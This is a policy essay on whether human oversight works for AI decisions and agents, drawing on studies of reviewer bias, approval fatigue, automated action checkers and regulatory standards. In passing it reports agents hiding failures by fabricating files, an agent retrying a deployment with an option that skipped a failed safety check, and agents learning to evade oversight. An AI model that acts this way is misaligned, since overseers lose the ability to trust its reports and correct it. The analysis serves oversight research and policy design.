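Overall accuracy can hide who is harmed by the mistakes, and preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons legislators give for human oversight. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight achieves this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would do. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI ignored both.

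The experiment ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from the fair AI, and 477 from the generic AI. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. Those with AI recommendations got more help than most real reviewers get: the researchers told them which kind of AI they had, warned those with the generic kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

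The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who used the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues report *algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. They rejected much of its advice, yet its bias still influenced their choices. A regulator therefore can't treat frequent overrides as proof that reviewers are protecting anyone, since reviewers may override recommendations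 they should have accepted.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer, and they put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Joint Research Centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It recommends fairness in the system's design, training and a supportive culture in the organisation, clear guidelines on overriding, and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

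The AI in that experiment was a fairly simple statistical model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied recommendations like those large language models make. They asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI that preferred applicants of particular races. Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 percent of the time. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the bias fell by only 13 percent when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious associations. Because Wilson and colleagues scripted the recommendations, their experiment measures how people respond to a biased model, not how biased current models are.

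Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. They became significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. However, Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite cases in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems.

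### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, draws a much broader conclusion from evidence of this kind. In Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make their use of algorithms acceptable. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.
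2. Such policies protect the public only if people can recognise a bad output and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this.
4. The policies therefore leave the harms of faulty algorithms largely in place.
5. They also make those algorithms look safe, which encourages agencies to adopt them and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility when things go wrong.
6. Human oversight should therefore stop being the central safeguard.

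The bird pictures show that people sometimes improve on a machine, so the third premise is too strong if it means they never do. But the argument still works with a weaker premise. If an agency has no evidence that its own reviewers catch errors, the public has no reason to feel protected by them, even if reviewers elsewhere do well.

The fifth premise contains two claims. One is that the promise of oversight leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. This is hard to test, and Michigan fits it poorly, because the state ran MIDAS without human involvement and promised human involvement only after people sued. Removing a review requirement might make agencies more cautious or lead to more systems like MIDAS.

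The claim about responsibility has better support. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. A new navigation system had let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it, partly because the notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Nobody who had developed or deployed the technology faced any known consequences. A caseworker who approves 400 claims a day could similarly be blamed for an AI system's errors while the people who built and deployed it face no consequences.

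Green proposes replacing human oversight with *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must show empirical evidence for any form of human oversight it proposes. The public must then have a chance to review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Under this scheme, the benefits agency would have to run a trial of its review process, not just promise that caseworkers will review every claim. It could, for example, give caseworkers past claims whose right answers it already knows. It would then have to publish how many of the agent's mistakes they caught. If they caught very few, the agency would have to change the review, improve the agent or give up the plan.

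The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it has weaknesses. A public body can approve a poor study if none of its members understand statistics, and a trial goes out of date when the provider replaces the underlying model. Small agencies would also struggle to pay for the research unless they could share it.

### The reply that poor conditions produce poor results

Defenders of human oversight can answer that most of the failures come from offices where nobody could have done the job well. The EDPS paper gives many examples. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which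 ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices for welfare recipients. Many processed them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume.

Neither case shows what a reviewer with time and authority would have achieved. Green accepts at least part of this diagnosis. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that "oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule". The disagreement is over whether better conditions would make the policy work.

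The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Three of them (a means of intervening, the relevant information and real power to override) match conditions in the reading procedure. The fourth, which the procedure lacks, is "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. Robodebt shows why this commitment matters. Staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but their targets discouraged them from doing so. The EDPS also asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and assure them that they will not suffer for overriding the system.

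Good conditions are not enough, however. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had explanations, a warning and a financial incentive, but still adopted the generic AI's bias. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. The EDPS calls oversight one of several complementary measures and does not claim that it can make a defective system safe. It defines oversight as "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that definition, an agency that has provided good conditions still has to check whether its decisions improved.

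### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, helps to separate the problems that better review conditions can fix from those they can't. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe the overseer's work as *signal detection*, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds their account into a general framework for oversight. The signal is an error by the AI. The reviewer may object to a wrong decision (a *hit*), let a wrong decision through (a *miss*), object to a sound decision (a *false alarm*) or let a sound decision through.

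How often each happens depends on two separate things: the reviewer's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell wrong decisions from sound ones, and their *response bias*, or how much suspicion they need before objecting. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, badly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training can all prevent reviewers from noticing the relevant cues. Better conditions mainly improve sensitivity. Threatening reviewers with discipline for every override changes their response bias, because they still see the problem but keep quiet.

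False alarms matter because a reviewer who overturns a sound decision creates an error. Suppose the caseworkers catch half of the agent's mistakes and wrongly reverse 2 percent of its sound decisions. If the agent gets 20 percent of its 400 daily claims wrong, it makes 80 mistakes. The caseworkers correct 40 and add about 6, so review reduces the errors to about 46. If a better agent gets only 2 percent wrong, it makes 8 mistakes. The same caseworkers correct 4 and add about 8, so review increases the errors to about 12.

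In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, *H* is the share of those that reviewers correct, and *F* is the share of sound decisions that they spoil. At a 2 percent error rate, *H* must be more than 49 times *F*. This arithmetic may explain part of the pattern in the meta-analyses, where people tended to make a superior AI worse.

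Real reviewers don't keep the same habits when errors become rare. Someone who has seen fifty sound decisions in a row will reasonably need more evidence before objecting to the next one. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each claim gives the caseworker a certain level of suspicion, which varies along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong decisions sits two standard deviations above the curve for sound ones. That distance, written *d′*, is the caseworker's sensitivity. A caseworker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total should object when suspicion exceeds the average for sound decisions by

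*d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′* standard deviations.

With *d′* = 2, the model gives these results for a day's 400 claims:

| Agent's error rate | Wrong decisions | Share caught | Missed | Sound decisions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 80 | 62 percent | 30 | 14 |
| 2 percent | 8 | 17 percent | 7 | 1 |

The caseworker is equally perceptive in both rows, with the same training and time. The only change is that errors have become rarer, and the share the caseworker catches has fallen by almost three quarters. Fewer claimants suffer a missed error because the agent makes fewer errors, but the review now contributes very little to that result.

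An agency can get caseworkers to challenge more decisions by telling them that a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At the 2 percent error rate, the model's caseworker would then catch 58 percent of wrong decisions but also challenge about 14 sound ones a day. If a challenge only sends the claim to a colleague for a second look, a false alarm just takes up staff time. If a challenge reverses the decision, the number of wrong decisions rises from 8 to about 18, which may put the agency over a cap on errors.

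The model's assumption that sensitivity stays constant is generous. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that during long monitoring "attention drifts, anomalies become familiar, vigilance erodes". The group, which includes two of the three researchers who proposed the signal-detection account, describes review as "empirically fragile" even for single, distinct outputs, without the further difficulties that agents bring.

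A trial of the benefits agency's review should therefore record false alarms as well as hits, and the mix of claims needs as much care as the scoring. Researchers can plant known errors among ordinary claims, and they will want plenty of them because 8 errors give a very rough estimate. But if one claim in five is wrong during the trial, the caseworkers in the model will catch 62 percent of the errors, and the agency will report a success that disappears when the caseworkers return to ordinary claims, of which one in fifty is wrong.

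## Testing the assumptions against AI agents

In most of the experiments on human review, people judged one finished output. An agent takes a series of actions, and only the last one looks like a decision. Suppose the benefits agent takes 20 actions on a typical claim. Along the way it passes the payslips to a second AI agent to read, and it ends by drafting a decision and a summary for the caseworker. Each of the six conditions in the reading procedure can fail at some point during those actions, even if all six held for the old scoring tool.

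### A distinct decision, seen before it takes effect

The benefits rule covers only the agent's last step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of programmers who work with AI agents, distinguishes between two things a person may have to check, the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. Researchers know little about whether people who check the code carefully also check the actions carefully. Similarly, a caseworker who carefully reads every draft refusal may never look at the letters that led to it.

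Checking the actions one at a time doesn't solve the problem. The agency may allow a ten-day deadline, a letter to the last recorded address and the closing of a claim when nobody replies. Together they cut off a claimant who has just moved house. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares approval screens, including one that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequence.

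Delegation makes the decision even harder to find. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised to the second agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason Anthropic checks its coding agent's work at hand-off. At the benefits agency, the second agent might report "income not verified" because it could not open a scanned payslip, and the first agent might then treat that as a fact about the claimant. The second agent would have made the choice that settled the claim, but no record would identify it as a decision.

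Someone must also see the decision before it takes effect, and agents rarely wait for review. According to Latent Space, the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. A programmer who checks after a minute can often undo the work, because version control keeps the earlier files. But a letter demanding a bank statement within ten days takes effect when the agent sends it.

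### Seventy-two seconds

One caseworker working eight hours without a break would have 72 seconds for each of the day's 400 claims. If a court held that the rule covered the agent's actions as well as its final decisions, the same caseworker would have 3.6 seconds for each of the day's 8,000 actions. The agency would need 20 caseworkers to get back to 72 seconds per action.

Hiring helps, since nine caseworkers can review all 400 final decisions if ten minutes is enough for each claim. But the number of actions per claim depends on the provider's design. If an update made the agent more thorough, so that it took 60 actions per claim instead of 20, the review time per action would fall to 1.2 seconds without anyone at the agency or in the legislature deciding anything.

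### What the reviewer knows

A caseworker with 72 seconds will mostly read the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating a file or using another source in place of one they could not reach. They also cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not match what drove its actions. Even an accurate summary can mislead. For example, "The claimant did not respond" may be true of someone who never got the letter.

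Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it built an automated checker for Claude Code. Human reviewers usually get an agent's explanation first, but the checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers tried adding the agent's explanations and the results its tools had returned, the checker got worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

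The raw record isn't much easier to use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests tend to show a command and not its effect. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that overseers can follow an agent in real time, and expect this to be hardest where agents work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents. They add that people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

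Mitchell and colleagues argue that the reviewer's knowledge also declines over time. People keep a skill by practising it, and the agent takes over the work that gave them practice. The agency then calls on the reviewer mainly for rare and difficult cases, which most need the lost skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues put it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve summaries that are fluent and easy to skim, and developers often train systems on users' approvals, so training may produce more of these summaries.

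One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Much of their evidence on lasting skill loss comes from self-reports and from other kinds of automation, so that claim is plausible but less well supported than the one about fatigue within a single session. The agency should probably worry most about new recruits, who may never have decided a claim by hand.

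### Undoing an action, and refusing one

Whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. Safin and Balta (2026) make this point about agents in public administration in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They separate changes that are easy to undo, such as a pending case note, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission. A caseworker's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover, and it doesn't reverse the disclosure if the agent sends a claimant's medical records to the wrong address.

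Gardhouse and colleagues also explain why attempts to halt or reverse an agent can fail. A kill switch works only if somebody can specify in advance the events that should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent keeps encountering new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and some actions leave none. The benefits agent is easy to switch off, but doing so may leave several hundred claimants waiting for a payment or working to a deadline. The halt isn't safe for them if the deadlines keep running while the agent is off.

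Authority has a similar gap, because a person who can reject one output may not control what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after being refused, which is often what the user wants. But in one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Similarly, if a caseworker overrules a benefits agent that refused a claim over a missing bank statement, the agent might refuse the claim again over unverified income. Although the caseworker used real authority, the claimant still loses unless somebody notices the second refusal.

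### How often people approve, bypass and interrupt

Nearly all the figures on how people supervise agents come from programming. In early 2026 agents were hardly used elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Coding agents ask permission before certain actions, so their developers have records of very many small reviews.

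Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93 percent. Approval rates this high could mean that the agent seldom asks to do anything dangerous, so Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

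Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated checker its default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had nothing at risk, and a caseworker with a legal duty might do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't explain the decline. A caseworker would get through fifty claims in an hour at 72 seconds each, but fifty actions in three minutes at 3.6 seconds each.

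Many users stop permission requests from appearing. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that allow practically any command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found "a sizable minority" of users of OpenAI's Codex agent doing much the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows the consequences. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve its own actions.

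According to Blockchain News, a study by Anthropic found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passes 40 percent by the time they have run 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Some of them may have made a sensible choice to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may stem more from fatigue and the pressure to deliver than from growing trust.

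### Three kinds of quiet failure

A rule fails *quietly* when it stops doing what its drafter wanted without a breach that a regulator would notice. Agents can cause this in three ways, each of which leaves different signs.

| Kind of failure | At the benefits agency | Signs in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance in form, with the purpose lost | Caseworkers approve claims in bursts without reading the files | Override rates near zero; seconds per approval; no extra time on complicated claims; planted errors that nobody catches |
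| A rule that no longer applies | The agent closes claims as "incomplete" or "withdrawn", which nobody counts as decisions | Fewer reviewed decisions per hundred claims received; more claims that end without a decision; a growing list of actions exempt from approval |
| A rule that the agency can meet only by giving up the agent | Caseworkers redo each step before the agent may go on | A growing queue of claims awaiting approval; an agent that is idle for most of the day; staffing back at its old level |

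The first kind is nominal review, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs of it. One is that reviewers no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise, which probably means they have stopped reviewing. No single sign proves much, and the agency needs to plant errors to tell whether reviewers are inattentive or the agent is excellent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever managers measure. For example, if the agency requires at least two minutes per file, some caseworkers will leave the file open and look at something else.

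In the second kind, people may carefully review everything the rule still covers, but some consequential cases no longer fall under it. When the agent closes a claim as incomplete, the claimant gets no money, just as if the claim had been refused, but the claim never enters the review queue. Programmers' permission rules have the same effect, because the approval system stays on but the commands that could do the most damage no longer reach it. Adding a nominal reviewer to escape a rule on "solely" automated decisions is another example.

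The third kind keeps the protection but defeats the purpose of using an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work on its own. A test that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026 shows how easily an agency could run into this problem. As Nannini and colleagues report it, an agent should not process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and act autonomously in ways that affect individuals, all without human oversight. The benefits agent does all three, since it reads documents from strangers, handles health and income records, and decides who gets paid. If the agency can't drop any of the three, it needs human oversight, and if a human must approve every action, the agent has to wait for each approval.

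This failure is easy to miss because nobody records the faster payments that claimants would have received. It can also turn into the first kind of failure, because a manager with 3,000 claims awaiting approval will be tempted to tell caseworkers to speed up. If a legislature would prefer that agencies not use such agents, it could ban them openly.

### Moving oversight to plans, limits and exceptions

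A defender of human oversight can fairly say that the figure of 3.6 seconds per action only counts against having people approve every action, which few people want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that such approval becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. It proposes that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that agents get more freedom as they prove reliable.

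One such point is the plan. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of its requests to act. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests this is because plans and file changes come with the fullest information, while most approval requests show one line of raw command. At the benefits agency, senior caseworkers could approve the agent's procedure, including which documents it asks for, how long it waits and when it may treat silence as a failure to cooperate. That would be a distinct decision, made before it affects anyone, and they would have days to think about it. The first three assumptions therefore hold for the procedure, though not for an individual claim, and only while the agent follows the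 procedure. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced programmers wrongly treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

Limits on what an agent can do can keep its actions reversible. Developers of coding agents use a *sandbox*, a closed area where the agent can work without asking, and require it to get permission for anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic reported that this cut permission requests by 84 percent. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging" for public bodies. For example, an agent might be able to create only pending records, which a caseworker can amend before they become final. The benefits agent might hold every refusal as pending for 14 days and tell the claimant why. That protects claimants even on days when no caseworker looks, but somebody has to choose the right limits. Participants in *Let the Agent Do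 It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than anyone had asked.

Sending only the exceptions to a person saves a lot of time. In one snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only 3 cases. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the setting. If the benefits agent had the same ratios, a caseworker would have to review 576 of its 8,000 daily actions without the automated reviewer, at 50 seconds each, and two or three with it.

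The arrangement replaces an assumption about a person with the assumption that the reviewing agent will identify what matters. OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90 percent of the test cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, and Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody should treat it as a guarantee. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewing agent missed 17 percent of 52 real cases. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic conceded that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the reviewing agent was "arguably a regression".

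Errors are harder to spot in benefit claims than in coding. The coding reviewers look for destructive acts, such as deleting a database or leaking a password, which often stand out. A wrongly refused claim looks just like a rightly refused one, so an exception filter that works the same way would let most wrong refusals through.

Even so, an agency that reviewed only plans and exceptions would breach the benefits rule as written, however well it did. A drafter who finds this reply convincing therefore has to change that rule. Article 14 is loose enough to allow all three arrangements, as long as people can still effectively oversee the system.

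### Better screens and working conditions

Designers can also help reviewers understand what they are approving. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a new permission screen on 16 people, 13 of whom had admitted to clicking "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. The usual button gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The new screen offered narrower choices, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, and every lasting permission that people granted through it was limited. The study is tiny, but the design is useful because it works for people who are barely paying attention.

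Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, look at related actions in one batch, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest that managers give a break or retraining to anyone who misses a planted error. They want organisations to separate the reviewer from whoever benefits when the agent's output is approved, and to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

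Measures like these best support the assumption that the reviewer understands the case, and the last two also support the assumption of authority. The measures do little to give the reviewer enough time, and some leave less of it. A caseworker who must write down a view before seeing the agent's has to decide the claim, which nobody can do properly in 72 seconds. Extra information also takes time to read, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with people who hope for better tools, but they argue that no screen can by itself cure the fatigue of a long session. They also mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so an agency under pressure may switch such features off.

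### Reading "effective" strictly

Courts don't have to accept a 3.6-second approval as review. European data protection authorities already refuse to count token gestures, and a court could read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as excluding them too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* would go further and require a *demonstrated* ability to override, tested by whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI.

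A reading like this turns the conditions that the drafter took for granted into duties. It supports the assumption about authority most, because a court can order an agency to drop obstacles such as requiring a supervisor's signature on every change. A court can also find that one caseworker is too few for 400 claims, which protects caseworkers' time and, through training, some of their understanding.

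Standards bodies could make such a reading predictable. Nannini and colleagues examined working drafts in which a single document, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. They argued that any standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps alone, and they flagged the risk that reinforcement learning teaches agents to evade oversight. Part 1 has since been narrowed to logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, with a public comment period from August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

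The new draft seems to suit agents better than the benefits rule does, judging by its table of contents. DIN lists clauses on the timeframe for reacting, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. The only heading about blocking unreviewed outputs is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the Act requires prior checks. A provider could use a clause on infeasibility to design better limits or to excuse the lack of a human, depending on how strictly the final text treats infeasibility.

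Strictness has two drawbacks. First, a strict rule may catch few offenders, because, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes, a regulator is no better than a client at verifying an overseer's real ability to override. Second, a court cannot give people an ability they lack. Where reviewers cannot follow an agent, a strict reading replaces nominal review with the third kind of failure, because the agency can comply only by giving up the agent. Nannini and colleagues reach that conclusion about high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, which they say cannot currently satisfy the AI Act.

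The benefits agency would reach the same point through staffing. If a court required three minutes of human attention for each of the 8,000 daily actions, the agency would need 50 caseworkers. They would spend an hour on each claim, which is probably enough time to decide it themselves.

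## Choosing between a design standard, a performance standard and a management-based rule

Paying fifty caseworkers to redo an AI agent's work is an expensive way to avoid mistakes. A legislature that mainly wants fewer wrong decisions could instead set a limit on them and let the agency decide how to meet it. American presidents have told regulators to prefer such rules since 1993. But there is less evidence for them than that preference suggests, and regulators could not apply them to some uses of AI.

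### The case for setting a result

The most familiar argument is that a firm can usually find a cheaper way to reach a given result because it knows its own staff and machines better than a regulator does. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, add that a required technology can demand too much in some places and too little in others. The benefits rule does both. It requires a caseworker to reread a simple renewal of a kind the agent never gets wrong, but requires only the same single review when a claimant has three employers and a foreign pension.

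Performance standards also leave room for innovation. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, a paper for the generally deregulatory Mercatus Center, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) argue that firms compete to find better methods when a rule rewards the result. A rule that prescribes a technology instead guarantees its seller a market. Similarly, a company that supplied reviewers to benefits agencies would have a reason to lobby against any law that let agencies do without them. Montgomery and colleagues think equivalence clauses help only partly, because a firm must still pay to look for an alternative without knowing whether the regulator will accept it.

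A rule that requires a result can outlast current technology. This is probably the argument that matters most for AI agents, because a provider may replace an agent's underlying model several times before a legislature can amend one statute. The National Academies give an example from offshore drilling. A 2016 US rule requires operators to keep the steel casing centred in the well, so that cement can surround it. The industry standard recommends a bow-shaped device for this, but the regulator chose not to require the device because other methods were emerging.

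American agencies still often use design standards, which prescribe how to comply. Montgomery and colleagues suggest this is because design standards are easier to analyse and enforce, some statutes call for them, and firms that profit from them lobby for them. Officials may also fear the effects of a badly written performance standard.

Doubts about performance standards are reasonable. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese repeats his view that their superiority is largely theoretical and says that we know "surprisingly little" about how they work in practice. Firms may cheat or pass the test in a way that defeats its purpose, and a standard built around one goal may sacrifice others. Flexible rules don't end disputes either, as businesses and environmental groups have both gone to court over American emission limits.

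May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, collects further drawbacks from the literature. A firm has little incentive to do better than the limit, and inspectors may disagree about what is acceptable. Small firms may prefer instructions, because working out their own method costs money. A town council that handles 3,000 claims a year might likewise prefer instructions to an error cap.

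### Three sums

Coglianese and Lazer take the goal as given and ask which kind of rule reaches it at the lowest cost to firms and government together. Competing drafts of an AI rule seldom offer the same protection, so a drafter also has to count the harm that each would leave. The best draft is the one with the lowest total of

*remaining harm* + *compliance cost* + *enforcement cost*.

Remaining harm is the damage from the mistakes that still happen. Compliance cost is what regulated parties spend on doing what the rule requires. Enforcement cost is what regulators, auditors and firms spend on finding out whether they have done it and on acting against breaches. (Coglianese and Lazer also count the cost of devising the rule, which can be large if the regulator must first discover what works.)

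Suppose a rule that every factory must fit a certain filter leaves £10 million of harm each year, and that factories spend £6 million a year complying with it and the regulator spends £1 million enforcing it, for a total of £17 million. An emissions limit would leave the same harm, but factories could meet it for £4 million because they could choose how to cut emissions. If the limit cost £2 million to enforce, the total would be £16 million and the limit would be the better rule, but if it cost £4 million, the total would be £18 million and the filter rule would be better. Since flexibility saves factories £2 million, the limit is better only if measuring emissions adds less than £2 million to the cost of enforcement.

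Coglianese and Lazer note that if governments could research, monitor and enforce at no cost, any type of rule would work. A regulator could write a technical rule in as much detail as needed and revise it whenever a better option appeared. The choice therefore depends on how much it costs to get the necessary information, which varies from problem to problem.

The total does not show who benefits and who is harmed. When the benefits agency saves money by reviewing less, any extra harm falls on the claimants. The three sums also leave out the right to a human decision, so a legislature that believes in that right would have to count its loss as a harm.

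### Looking for a direct comparison

The ideal study would put some firms under a design standard and similar firms under a performance standard with the same goal, then add up the three sums for each group. In The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, Lori Bennear and Coglianese wrote that they knew of no systematic analysis comparing the two for the same problem or in the same setting. They called the gap striking because a 2011 executive order already stated that American agencies "must" use performance standards where feasible.

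People often cite the US Acid Rain Program as proof that flexible rules save money. From 1995 it capped power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions and let the plants trade permits to emit. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015) estimated that it saved about $240 million in 2002. Two earlier studies had predicted annual savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion for that phase.

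The alternative that Chan and colleagues call "command-and-control" was a uniform performance standard rather than a design standard. It had the same total emissions, and each plant could choose between buying low-sulphur coal and fitting a scrubber to clean its exhaust. They left out the newer plants, including those built after September 1977, which an earlier law had in effect forced to fit scrubbers. Those plants came closest in the industry to being under a design standard. The $240 million is therefore what trading adds to a performance standard, and it doesn't help a drafter decide whether to have a performance standard at all.

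The study also shows a risk of capping only a total. Trading moved emissions from thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi to crowded ones in the east. Chan and colleagues estimated that health damage in 2002 was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had kept to its own allocation. This added damage is ten times the saving, but the two figures cover different sets of plants, so one can't be subtracted from the other. An error cap for benefits could go wrong similarly if the agency met it by making fewer mistakes on small claims and more on large ones.

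### Salmonella in meat plants

American meat regulation comes closer to a comparison, because a 1996 rule applied all three kinds of standard to the same plants. The design standard required set cleaning and sanitation tasks. The management-based part required each plant to write and follow a plan, called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). The plan had to cover where contamination could occur, the limit at each of those points and what staff would do if the process exceeded it. The performance standard limited how many of the government's samples could test positive for Salmonella and left the method to the plant. These tests could detect bacteria, which inspectors couldn't see or smell in the old "poke and sniff" inspections.

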